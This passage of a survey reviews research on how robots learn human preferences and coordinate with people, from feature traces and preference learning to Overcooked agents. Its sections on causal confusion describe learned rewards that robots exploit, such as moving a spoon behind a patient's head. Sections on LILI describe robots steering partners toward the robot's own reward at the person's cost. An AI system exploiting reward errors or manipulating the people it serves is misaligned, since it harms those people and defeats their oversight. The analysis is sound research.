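This is the noisily rational model with a feature in place of the reward, so the network can still learn from a trace made with an unsteady hand. If the training data contained only ordered pairs, the network could use a different scale for each trace. The data therefore also include ties, which encourage the network to give all the starting points one value and all the end points another. A few traces provide a lot of training data. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the study, contains 741 ordered pairs, and ten traces together add 90 ties.

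The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it could not explain, changes the weight of the feature that the push altered most, and replans its path.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first tested this on a robot arm with seven joints, which an expert taught six features. These included the height above the table, the distance from the laptop and a rule to keep further from a person when in front of them than when at their side. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Most of the learned features were close to the true ones. The hardest, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

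Even these focused lessons produced some false associations. Positions and orientations were correlated in the data, and the network had trouble learning from both together, so the reported results use one or the other.

The most important comparison is with learning the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The baseline was a neural network trained by inverse reinforcement learning. It had the same known features and more recorded states, because demonstrations were longer than traces. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, and paths planned with it between 100 random start and goal pairs scored better. The baseline did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

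One likely reason is that a trace starts over the laptop, while a good demonstration never passes over it and so contains little information about how bad that would be. A trace also separates what matters from how much it matters, which a demonstration mixes together. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method along these lines by having the person teach every feature before demonstrating how to combine them.

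Twelve people who had not used the method before also taught three features each. Because of the pandemic, they did this by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a sample of twelve is weak evidence that there was no difference. When the researchers combined these features with an expert's corrections, the rewards were still better than those of the baseline, which had expert demonstrations on the real arm. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

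### Asking which behaviours are alike

Feature traces require a person to know what they are trying to teach. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give people an easier task in *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning). The person watches three paths of the robot arm and picks the two most alike. A person who cares about the arm staying low and far from the laptop should group two paths that do both, even if the paths look different.

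A network turns each path into a short list of numbers, an embedding, and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. If the person groups paths A and B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0).

The loss reaches zero once C's distances to A and to B each exceed the distance between A and B by at least the margin α. Until then, training pulls A and B together and pushes C away, which makes this a contrastive loss. The robot then freezes the network and learns preferences on top of it. It shows a person pairs of paths, asks which path in each pair is better, and fits a reward that makes the answers probable under the noisily rational model. Learning what matters takes the most effort, but the result can be reused for many people and many preferences.

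In simulation, a program played the teacher by computing four true features and grouping the two closest paths. One environment was a small grid, and the other was a simulated arm whose paths each consisted of 2,037 numbers. The baselines were:

- a network trained to compress and reconstruct paths without any human input;
- networks trained on the preferences of one, 10 or 50 simulated people;
- an untrained network with random weights.

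With 1,000 answers, SIRL predicted the true features best and led to the most accurate predictions of new preferences in both environments. With only 100 answers on the arm, it was no better than the random network. The random network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest that preference training can teach a network features that merely correlate with the answers, and that a wrong bias is worse for later learning than no bias.

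The effect was much smaller with people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and then 100 preference questions about an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen. The learned representation predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network did, and it predicted preferences significantly better (p = 0.025), even when the researchers trained it on nine people and tested it on the tenth (p = 0.043). But the random network was the only baseline in this study, so the evidence that the method outperforms preference training comes only from simulated teachers.

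Some participants also struggled when the two features conflicted. If one path is low and near the laptop, a second is high and near it, and a third is low and far from it, which paths seem most similar depends on which feature the person weighs more. Similarity answers may therefore reflect some of the preferences they are supposed to leave out.

### A reward that passes its test and fails in use

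*SIRL* evaluated a learned reward mainly by how well it predicted preferences it had not been trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show that this measure can be badly misleading in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated task where a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon.

Tien and colleagues generated paths by adding different amounts of random movement to a well-trained feeding policy. A program then compared the paths using the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, and the learned reward correctly predicted 97.6% of the comparisons held back for testing. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize the learned reward. The resulting robot fed the patient successfully 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

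The learned reward measured distance from the mouth incorrectly. Almost every recorded path approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. A sensible score would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −d. The two scores are identical at 10, 5 and 0 centimetres, so comparisons among ordinary paths cannot distinguish them. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the sensible score is −10, while −d gives +10, which is higher than the score of 0 at the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

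Held-out comparisons did not expose the error because they came from the same collection of paths as the training data. In searching for the highest score, reinforcement learning reached positions that were rare in that collection, where training had not corrected the network's errors. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, against 124 for the policy that fed the patient properly, so the failure was not due to a poor search. On the true reward, the two policies scored −27 and 129, respectively.

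The two other tasks went worse:

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Reaching a target point | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly more common with high reward in the training data, and the robot extended this weak association far beyond the recorded data by spinning. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that only accompanies the true cause. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly helped the reaching robot but did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

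A missing input was even more damaging. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked 97% of the time, hiding the food particles from the reward network cut success to 4%. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food had fallen off. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so information about the food was needed only to learn what the person wanted.

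Noise in the teacher's answers also made the robot's behaviour worse, but it didn't always lower test accuracy. With two of the noisy teachers, test accuracy was at least as high as with an error-free teacher, even though the behaviour was far worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training data, and performance fell further.

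In the main experiments, the program answered according to the true reward, and it answered far more questions than any volunteer would, so these results don't depend on a person being hard to understand. The results don't show that real preference data would fail at these rates, because the coverage of the experimental data depended on how the researchers generated the paths. Data that included spoons behind the head would have corrected this mistake.

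Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, try to choose more informative comparisons. In some of their gridworlds, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the robot goes straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a learned reward function that confuses the two rewards the robot for standing still anywhere. They pick the recorded path whose rank would most reduce the network's uncertainty and ask the teacher where it belongs in an ordered list.

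In a gridworld with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7 with this method. The spread between runs fell from 12.8 to 2.0 because fewer runs settled on the false goal. Each method had five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The method also chooses among existing paths, so it cannot help if none of them separates the true feature from the one that occurs with it.

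### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can create the missing example by changing the scene. Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop, and the person wants the robot to avoid only the laptop. Every feature trace that moves the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. "Distance from the cup" and "distance from the laptop" rank the states almost identically, so the robot can't tell from more traces of this kind which one the person meant.

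In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move objects in a virtual scene. If the person slides the laptop away while the arm and the cup stay put, a feature based on distance from the cup has the same value throughout the trace, so it cannot explain why the situation is improving.

The experiments compared the original feature-trace network with new ones that describe the scene object by object. The most successful of these, the relational model, receives the hand's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties such as "open" or "fragile". For this network, moving the laptop left is the same as moving the hand right, so it can learn from both kinds of trace.

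With the cup beside the laptop, no network learned the right feature from movements of the arm, and all of them penalized the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. Networks that had to learn the spatial relations penalized too wide an area, and the original network could not connect the feature with the laptop at all. The choice of input therefore mattered as much as the use of traces that moved the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would think of moving the right object.

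In a third scenario, the robot should avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. A weighted sum of "near the laptop" and "cup is open" cannot express this, because moving away from the laptop changes the sum by the same amount whether the cup is open or closed. The robot needs a feature that combines both conditions.

Ngui and colleagues added training traces with a closed cup, for which every state should have the same value. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open or closed, so it learned the same feature for both. Two of the networks that computed relations themselves came close to zero error with the closed cup. This suggests that they handle such conditions better than the relational model, although they represent distance less precisely.

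Combinations of this kind are also hard to learn from preferences. In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, a movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward network received all of these measurements, but neither more data nor a larger network was enough for it to learn the combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

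### Correcting the features in words

A person can state some distinctions more easily than they can demonstrate them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after a spoken or typed correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX takes three steps:

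1. It checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the language model names a new feature and writes the code that computes it.
2. It looks for a broader purpose behind the correction and widens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronics.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance from a wooden bowl.

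The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. This makes sense because people can say in a sentence what matters, but the sentence is often vague about how much.

The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and a single request to the language model for a new list. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simple navigation scenarios. When a scenario required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other methods scored 0.69, 0.83 and 0.78. In simulated tabletop tasks with five corrections in a row, FLEX continued to perform well, while the other methods accumulated irrelevant features or failed to adapt when new objects appeared.

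Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Its advantage over the remove-only method was significant only for understanding of intent. The researchers also replayed the corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

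The step from laptop to all electronics is a guess that comes from the language model, not the person. It plays the same role as the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a robot needs. The guess was usually right in these tests because the researchers had defined the true preference as avoiding all electronics. But someone with an expensive laptop and an old waterproof phone may care only about the laptop. The FLEX researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The method also ignores words about degree, as in "stay even further away".

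### One encoder for many users

Teaching features takes effort, so it would help if one representation could serve many people. *SIRL*'s test on a tenth person is small-scale evidence that it can. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try a different kind of shared encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into a representation. They train it on pooled recordings from all users, without the preference labels, to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. They then freeze the encoder and alternate between sorting users into a few groups and learning one reward for each group, until the groups and rewards fit each other.

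The users in the experiments were 30 programs that each gave 50 or 100 labels, marking the movements of simulated walking robots as good or bad. Every program weighed three qualities, such as steady posture and energy efficiency. With five groups, the method separated users by their true weights about twice as well as the best alternative, scoring 0.54 against 0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect separation. Replacing the shared encoder with an ordinary network lowered average satisfaction in all four environments, from 0.77 to 0.64 for a hopping robot but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for a running one.

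This test favoured the encoder. Posture, speed and energy use all help predict how a robot will move next, so a network trained to predict movement is likely to represent them. It is less likely to represent whose mug the robot is holding, or whether a laptop is below it, if neither affects the motion. Consistent with this, the network trained only to reconstruct paths did much worse than the other baselines on the simulated arm in *SIRL*.

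Once the robot has a representation, it also has to choose its questions well. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, take the features as given and ask users to rank robot behaviours. They note that the robot learns most from rankings of behaviours it currently scores as equal, but as its estimate improves, these behaviours tend to be mediocre by the user's standards. If the robot always asks the most informative question, the user therefore sees no progress. Their method proposes behaviours that are near the current best guess but different enough to tell apart. Participants who taught an arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to gesture preferred this method to the alternatives.

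### Matching videos of people and robots

Some recent work uses similar language for a different problem, how to teach robots skills from videos of people handling objects. Researchers want to use these videos because they are plentiful and robot recordings are expensive. This is difficult because a network may give very different embeddings to a human hand lifting a cup and a gripper lifting the same cup.

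In *HARP-VLA*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of human and robot videos of the same task. They adjust the encoder for robot videos until each robot video is closer to its human partner than before, while keeping it distinct from videos of other tasks. They then use the result to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model's success rate on real tasks was 7.1 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's.

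*HARP-VLA* aligns videos of humans with videos of robots. Bobu, Peng and colleagues define φ_H as what a person attends to when judging the task, whereas in *HARP-VLA* the human side is a network's embedding of a video with a human in it. If one video shows a person carrying coffee over a laptop and another shows them carrying it around the laptop, the method can match each with a robot doing the same, but the matching doesn't indicate which route the person would want.

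The word "intent" can mislead in the same way. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IGRD*, extract what they call action intent from human and robot videos, and report that skills transfer better than with earlier methods. Their explicit intents are sequences of basic movements such as "move forward, grasp". Picking up a cup to drink from it and picking it up to wash it could have the same label. Such labels may well help a robot grasp the cup, but they don't specify what the robot should do with it or which objects to avoid on the way.

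### What the teachers already knew

In the experiments on teaching features, the researchers chose which features mattered and told the participants. Participants in the feature-trace study saw a picture of a practice feature before they taught it. Those in the *SIRL* study heard a description of both features first, and Bobu, Liu and colleagues say that they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. Participants who typed corrections for FLEX could see the goal path next to the robot's current one. These studies show that people can convey a feature they have been given. At home, a person may notice only that the robot makes them uneasy, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

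No study of feature teaching used more than six true features, and the *SIRL* participants dealt with only two. The difficulty probably grows faster than the number of features, because each new object on the table can also move along with the one that matters. Most of the robots also received exact positions of objects, which a home robot would have to estimate from images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) identifies the same limitation in earlier work and uses people's preferences to shape a visual representation instead. But preferences led to confident and wrong rewards in the feeding task, so a visual version needs testing on the robot's behaviour in scenes where the familiar associations no longer hold.

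## Training with simulated partners and testing with people

A person's preferences may stay the same while they teach a robot in a single lesson, but people who meet a robot day after day also change how they respond to it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who slows down when a self-driving car brakes in front of them. The car had no apparent reason to brake, so the next time they meet, the driver overtakes it. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that an action's chance of success stays the same over time, but here braking no longer slows the driver because the car has done it before.

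Reinforcement learning can take billions of steps, so researchers train robots mostly with simulated people. How much of the robots' skill carries over to real people depends on what the simulations leave out.

### A short code for a partner's strategy

Xie and colleagues' method, LILI (learning and influencing latent intent), divides time into interactions, such as single shots in a game of air hockey. The partner keeps to one strategy during an interaction and may change it before the next. The robot never observes the strategy. It records only its own states, actions and rewards, and it trains three networks on them:

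1. An encoder reads the record of the last interaction and outputs z, a list of eight numbers that stands for the strategy the partner will use next. This is the latent strategy.
2. A decoder takes z with the robot's current state and action, and predicts the robot's next state and reward.
3. A policy chooses the robot's actions from the current state and z.

Nobody labels the strategies, so the decoder's predictions supply the training signal. The encoder and decoder adjust together to maximise

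Σ log p(next state, reward | state, action, z),

summed over all the recorded steps. If the opponent is about to aim left, moving left will earn a reward and moving right will not. A code that is the same for both kinds of shot leads to poor predictions, and training changes it. But the code needs to contain only what affects the robot's own states and rewards. Two partners who act for different reasons can have the same code if the consequences for the robot are the same.

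The policy's objective is the sum of rewards from all future interactions, with later ones discounted by γ. This gives the robot a reason to influence its partner, because its actions now affect the strategy it will face next. In the simplest simulation, the robot chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the robot finished the last round inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI trained to maximize only the current round's reward learned to reach the target wherever it was. The full version earned more reward by learning to stop short of the target or overshoot it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point.

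In the air hockey experiment, one robot arm shot and another blocked. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked. A standard reinforcement learner without a latent strategy specialised in one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI stopped 91%. The blocker also received a bonus for blocks on the left. Against the version of LILI that considered only the current shot, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. Against the full version, it aimed left 41% of the time. It could aim left at most 50% of the time, since it never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

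There is much less evidence from people. One expert player, who followed the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots at each of two blockers. The standard learner stopped 18, and the version of LILI that does not try to influence its opponent stopped 29. Xie and colleagues had intended to test the full version with people too, but it was too brittle because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle. This worked against another robot but failed when people shot imperfectly.

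### Partners who change how they respond

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. People differ in how they respond to a robot, and one person may respond differently after an hour. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore gives the encoder the last four interactions instead of one. The encoder needs several to infer how the partner reacts to the robot, because a single interaction can show only what the partner did. When the robot meets someone new, it keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the movement with the highest predicted reward from those it has already learned.

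In a test with 18 participants, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table in each round, and the participant stacked them. The robot's reward was highest for one tower, and nobody told the participants which. Within 35 rounds, the robot learned to space out the blocks so that people took them in the right order. Over the last five rounds, it earned significantly more reward than a robot using an earlier method, which often left all the blocks at a similar distance.

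This test was more favourable than it sounds. Parekh and colleagues expected almost everyone to build from the bottom up, so they gave each participant one of three rules: build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The robot had practised with simulated partners who followed the first two rules. If participants were split evenly across the two methods and three rules, each combination had three people.

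Parekh and Losey (2022) gave people more freedom in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*. In their game of tag, 22 participants chose where to hide on a circle, and a virtual robot that had never played before tried to reach them. The only restriction was that nobody could move more than a quarter of the circle at a time, because people in pilot games always went to the opposite side. Over 15,000 rounds, the new method caught people 37% more often than LILI did. That is about 680 rounds per participant with each method, which would be a long training period for a household robot.

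In a second study, Parekh and Losey trained a robot arm on 10,000 rounds with a simulated human, then gave it only 30 rounds with each of 11 participants. Each round, the participant picked one of five blocks and the robot tried to pick the same one, although it never saw the choice and learned only from its reward. The new method matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people. LILI reached for the middle block 87% of the time, while its human partners chose that block in 34% of rounds. The reward depended on distance, so the middle was the safest place to reach for a robot without a useful prediction. However, the participants were told to follow a consistent pattern rather than choose at random, which made them easier to predict than people who had never thought about a pattern.

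### Whose reward the robot is steering towards

A robot's influence on a person can help both of them. When the two approach each other in a corridor, both save time if the robot commits early to one side and the person takes the other. If the two really share a reward, any influence that raises the robot's return raises the person's by the same amount. The robot car that edged towards another driver's lane was instead trying to learn the driver's state, not to change it.

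But LILI's objective contains only the robot's reward, so it leaves out the person's discomfort. Suppose a robot passes parts to a worker on the left or the right. It earns 10 points for each part on the left, where its arm reaches easily, and 8 on the right, which the worker finds more comfortable. If it fumbles one handover on the right, it loses 3 points, and the worker switches to the left for good. With γ = 0.9, the extra 2 points in every later round are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18, six times the loss from the fumble.

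The game of tag is a mild real example. Participants were trying not to be caught, and the robot could reach the upper half of the circle more easily. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with the new method than with LILI, so the robot had made them easier to catch. In the tower study, it did not matter to people which tower they built, so influencing them did them no harm. Xie and colleagues' example of a car that gets drivers to follow it so that they slow down before roadworks lies in between. Slower traffic protects everyone near the roadworks, including a driver who would rather have overtaken.

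A robot whose objective includes the person's reward must still learn that reward from behaviour it has already influenced. After the fumble, the worker takes every part on the left. A robot that assumes noisy rationality and ignores its own influence will infer that the worker prefers the left, when in fact a reliable handover on the right was no longer among the worker's options. Freedman and colleagues described the same mistake using the example of a shopper who saw only one packet of peanuts.

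### Practising with a copy or with a model of people

A robot can misread its partner even when they share the payoff. Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each delivery. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to find out whether an agent that will work with people needs to train with a model of people.

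The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success may not extend to teamwork. In a game against an opponent, the agent plans for the opponent's best move, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their small examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a matching example with a partner, the agent relies on the partner to choose well and expects 8 points, but gets 1 when the partner errs.

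Researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and divided the games into two sets. They trained a network on one set to imitate human play, then used it as a practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent. They trained a second imitator, the human proxy, on the other set and kept it for testing. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy. The agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better with the proxy than the self-play agents did.

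The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person yielded. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

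The advantage was smaller with 60 real participants, each paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two, and the overall difference was significant. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, for example, the self-play agents always carried soup by the same route, even when their partner was in the way. People noticed and moved, which the proxy couldn't do, so testing with the proxy made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

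A slightly wrong human model could also be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program in two of the kitchens. It did well when it had the exact proxy it would work with, but got stuck in loops when it had the imitator trained on the other half of the games.

### Failures in unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with an imitator of human play helped only because it added variety, and not because the imitator resembled a person. The imitator wanders more than a self-play agent, so it exposes the learner to more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because practising with a varied population of agents had not solved the problem.

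Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the idea with agents from separate training runs. They let the agents play together, saved every tenth situation that arose, and used the saved situations as starting points for further self-play. No agent ever trained with a different agent, so they could not develop shared habits. They only saw more of the kitchen. The average scores were:

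| Kitchen | With itself | With another agent | With another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The agents had failed together largely because they reached situations that neither had practised. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination, which casts doubt on years of methods evaluated only there. Their claim that varied starts nearly close the gap in every kitchen is too strong. In the Coordination Ring, the agents' scores with themselves also rose, to 269, and 60% of the original gap remained.

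Some of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues credited to a model of people may therefore have come from the model's erratic movements. The new experiment does not settle this because all its partners were programs. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents coordinated almost perfectly with one another, yet this was one of the kitchens where Carroll and colleagues' participants did better with the agent trained on human play. The two teams trained their agents differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that success between separately trained agents is weak evidence of success with people.

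People also create situations that trained agents rarely create. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, including those trained with a human model. When a player left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe, to make coordination matter more. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to an agent from another training run. In one of these kitchens, agents averaged 154 points when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with others. Scores could fall below zero because wrong deliveries lost points. Training from varied starts raised the average with others only to −17. None of the four methods the researchers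 tested came close to solving the new kitchens.

### The tomato soup

An agent can also fail because its partner wants something that none of its practice partners wanted. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Yu, Gao and colleagues built a kitchen that accepts either onion or tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. They trained an agent by fictitious co-play, which creates a pool of self-play agents, adds earlier and less skilled versions of each, and trains a final agent to work with all of them. Every agent in the pool cooked only onion soup because that was the fastest way to score.

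When the final agent met a partner who was putting tomatoes in the pot, it added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Saving the situations that arose between the agents in the pool would not have helped, because none of those agents ever cooked with tomatoes.

Yu and colleagues give half the practice partners a hidden reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relies on similar freedom in choosing a reward, but here that freedom is useful because it lets researchers generate a wide range of partners without knowing what any real person wants.

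With a scripted partner who only added tomatoes, the new agent scored 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for three agents whose practice partners had all played to score points. Yu and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent spoiled a tomato soup an average of 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others, and it was the only agent that ever added a tomato correctly. Participants who played freely also preferred it. Their preference is better evidence that the agent helps people than the score is, because people told to score highly may give up on tomatoes and follow the agent.

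The new agent still maximises the game's score. It helps with tomato soup because its practice partners never changed their preferences, whatever it did, so it scored highest by accommodating them. If the partners had been willing to change, the same objective would have rewarded the agent for pushing them towards onions.

### Harder partners and larger trials

Random preferences are one way to vary the practice partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead penalise practice partners for entering chosen situations, which forces them to find another way to do the task. In one test, four agents have to reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the penalised partners scored 957 with agents from other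 runs.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the partners a learning agent handles worst. The researchers first train a network on games between cooperative agents to turn a short code into a way of playing, and then freeze it. A second program searches for codes that maximise regret, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the learner. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 20 with the learner has a regret of 80, so the learner gets more practice with it. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with either and has a regret of zero. When the researchers instead searched for the partners with the lowest joint score, they often found partners that did nothing useful.

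In a test, 40 participants each played with six different agents. In a kitchen with two kinds of soup, the new agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In the simpler Counter Circuit kitchen, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were near the maximum.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchen as well as the partner. Their agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner will do. They tested it with 73 participants in two kitchens it had not trained in. Four of the five rival methods had trained in those kitchens, but the agent scored significantly higher than all five. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating.

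This agent's internal code suggests what it had learned about its partners. From the code, a simple classifier could identify whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it added an onion to the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but used another pot to make sure of finishing one soup if its partner was not. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, its estimate of skill loosely matched how much experience participants said they had. Zhang and colleagues note that the code captures broad skill, not what a particular partner intends to do next. An agent can therefore work better with people without knowing precisely what they intend.

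### What a simulated human can certify

Parekh and Losey use a robot's performance with a sample of training partners to calculate a limit on how poorly it will perform, on average, with new ones. The limit holds with high probability. In simulations, they trained the robot with 10 to 40 partners and tested it with 1,000 more, and its measured performance stayed within the limit. The guarantee requires the new partners to come from the same distribution as the training partners. A program that generates partners ensures this by design, but nobody knows whether the people who will use a robot come from the distribution it trained on.

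When Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would escape the robot in tag, the answers included four rules that their generator did not produce, such as jumping to a random point on the opposite side of the circle. Every method performed worse when the simulated partner switched to these rules, and the new method needed up to 1,000 rounds to recover. Testing in simulation can therefore show that a robot handles the simulated behaviours, but it is harder to find out which behaviours are missing.

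Fitting the simulation to human data does not answer that question. Yu and colleagues found that the imitators from Carroll and colleagues' study reproduced only a narrow range of the ways people play. Those imitators had also learned only from kitchens without tomatoes, so more games with them could not have revealed the spoiled soup. A failure with a simulated partner is more informative than a success if a person might act the same way, because it gives the designers a specific case to investigate. Even then, people may cope with the robot better than the simulated partner does.

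People's ability to adapt can hide a safety problem. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people and self-play agents collided until the person gave way, and the pair then delivered the soup and scored. A collision in Overcooked wastes only a few moves. A robot arm that behaved the same way could be dangerous and still score well, because the people around it had learned to keep clear.

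## Laboratory trials of robots that notice or resolve their own misreading

A robot arm's failed predictions can show that it misreads people, even when its score no longer does because people have learned to keep clear of it. If the robot expects a hand to keep moving towards one cup and the hand turns back, the person may want the other cup, or the robot's model of the person may be wrong. A robot with a fixed β can only conclude that the person wants the other cup. Several research teams have built robots that also consider whether their model is wrong, and others have built robots that look for more evidence of what the person wants.

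### Inferring β together with the goal

The noisily rational model gives the probability of an action for any combination of goal and β. A robot can therefore treat each combination as one hypothesis and apply Bayes' rule to all of them at once:

P(goal, β | action) = P(action | goal, β)·P(goal, β) / Σ P(action | g, b)·P(g, b),

where the sum runs over every goal g and every value b on the robot's lists. Adding up the results for one goal across all values of β gives the belief in that goal. Adding them up for one β across all goals shows how well the model is working. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β the robot's model confidence. A low value means that the model explains the movement badly, even though the person may be behaving quite sensibly.

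In the two-cup example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to β being 0 or 5 and has no information about which cup the person wants. The person's hand moves once towards A and then, at the same costs, once towards B.

| Hypothesis | Probability of moving towards A | Probability of moving towards B | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, β = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0066 |
| Wants B, β = 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
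| Wants A, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wants B, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The four hypotheses started out equally likely, so the probability that β is 0 is now 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0066), or 97%. At β = 0 the goal has no influence on the movement, so the robot now considers it very likely that its model doesn't explain the movement.

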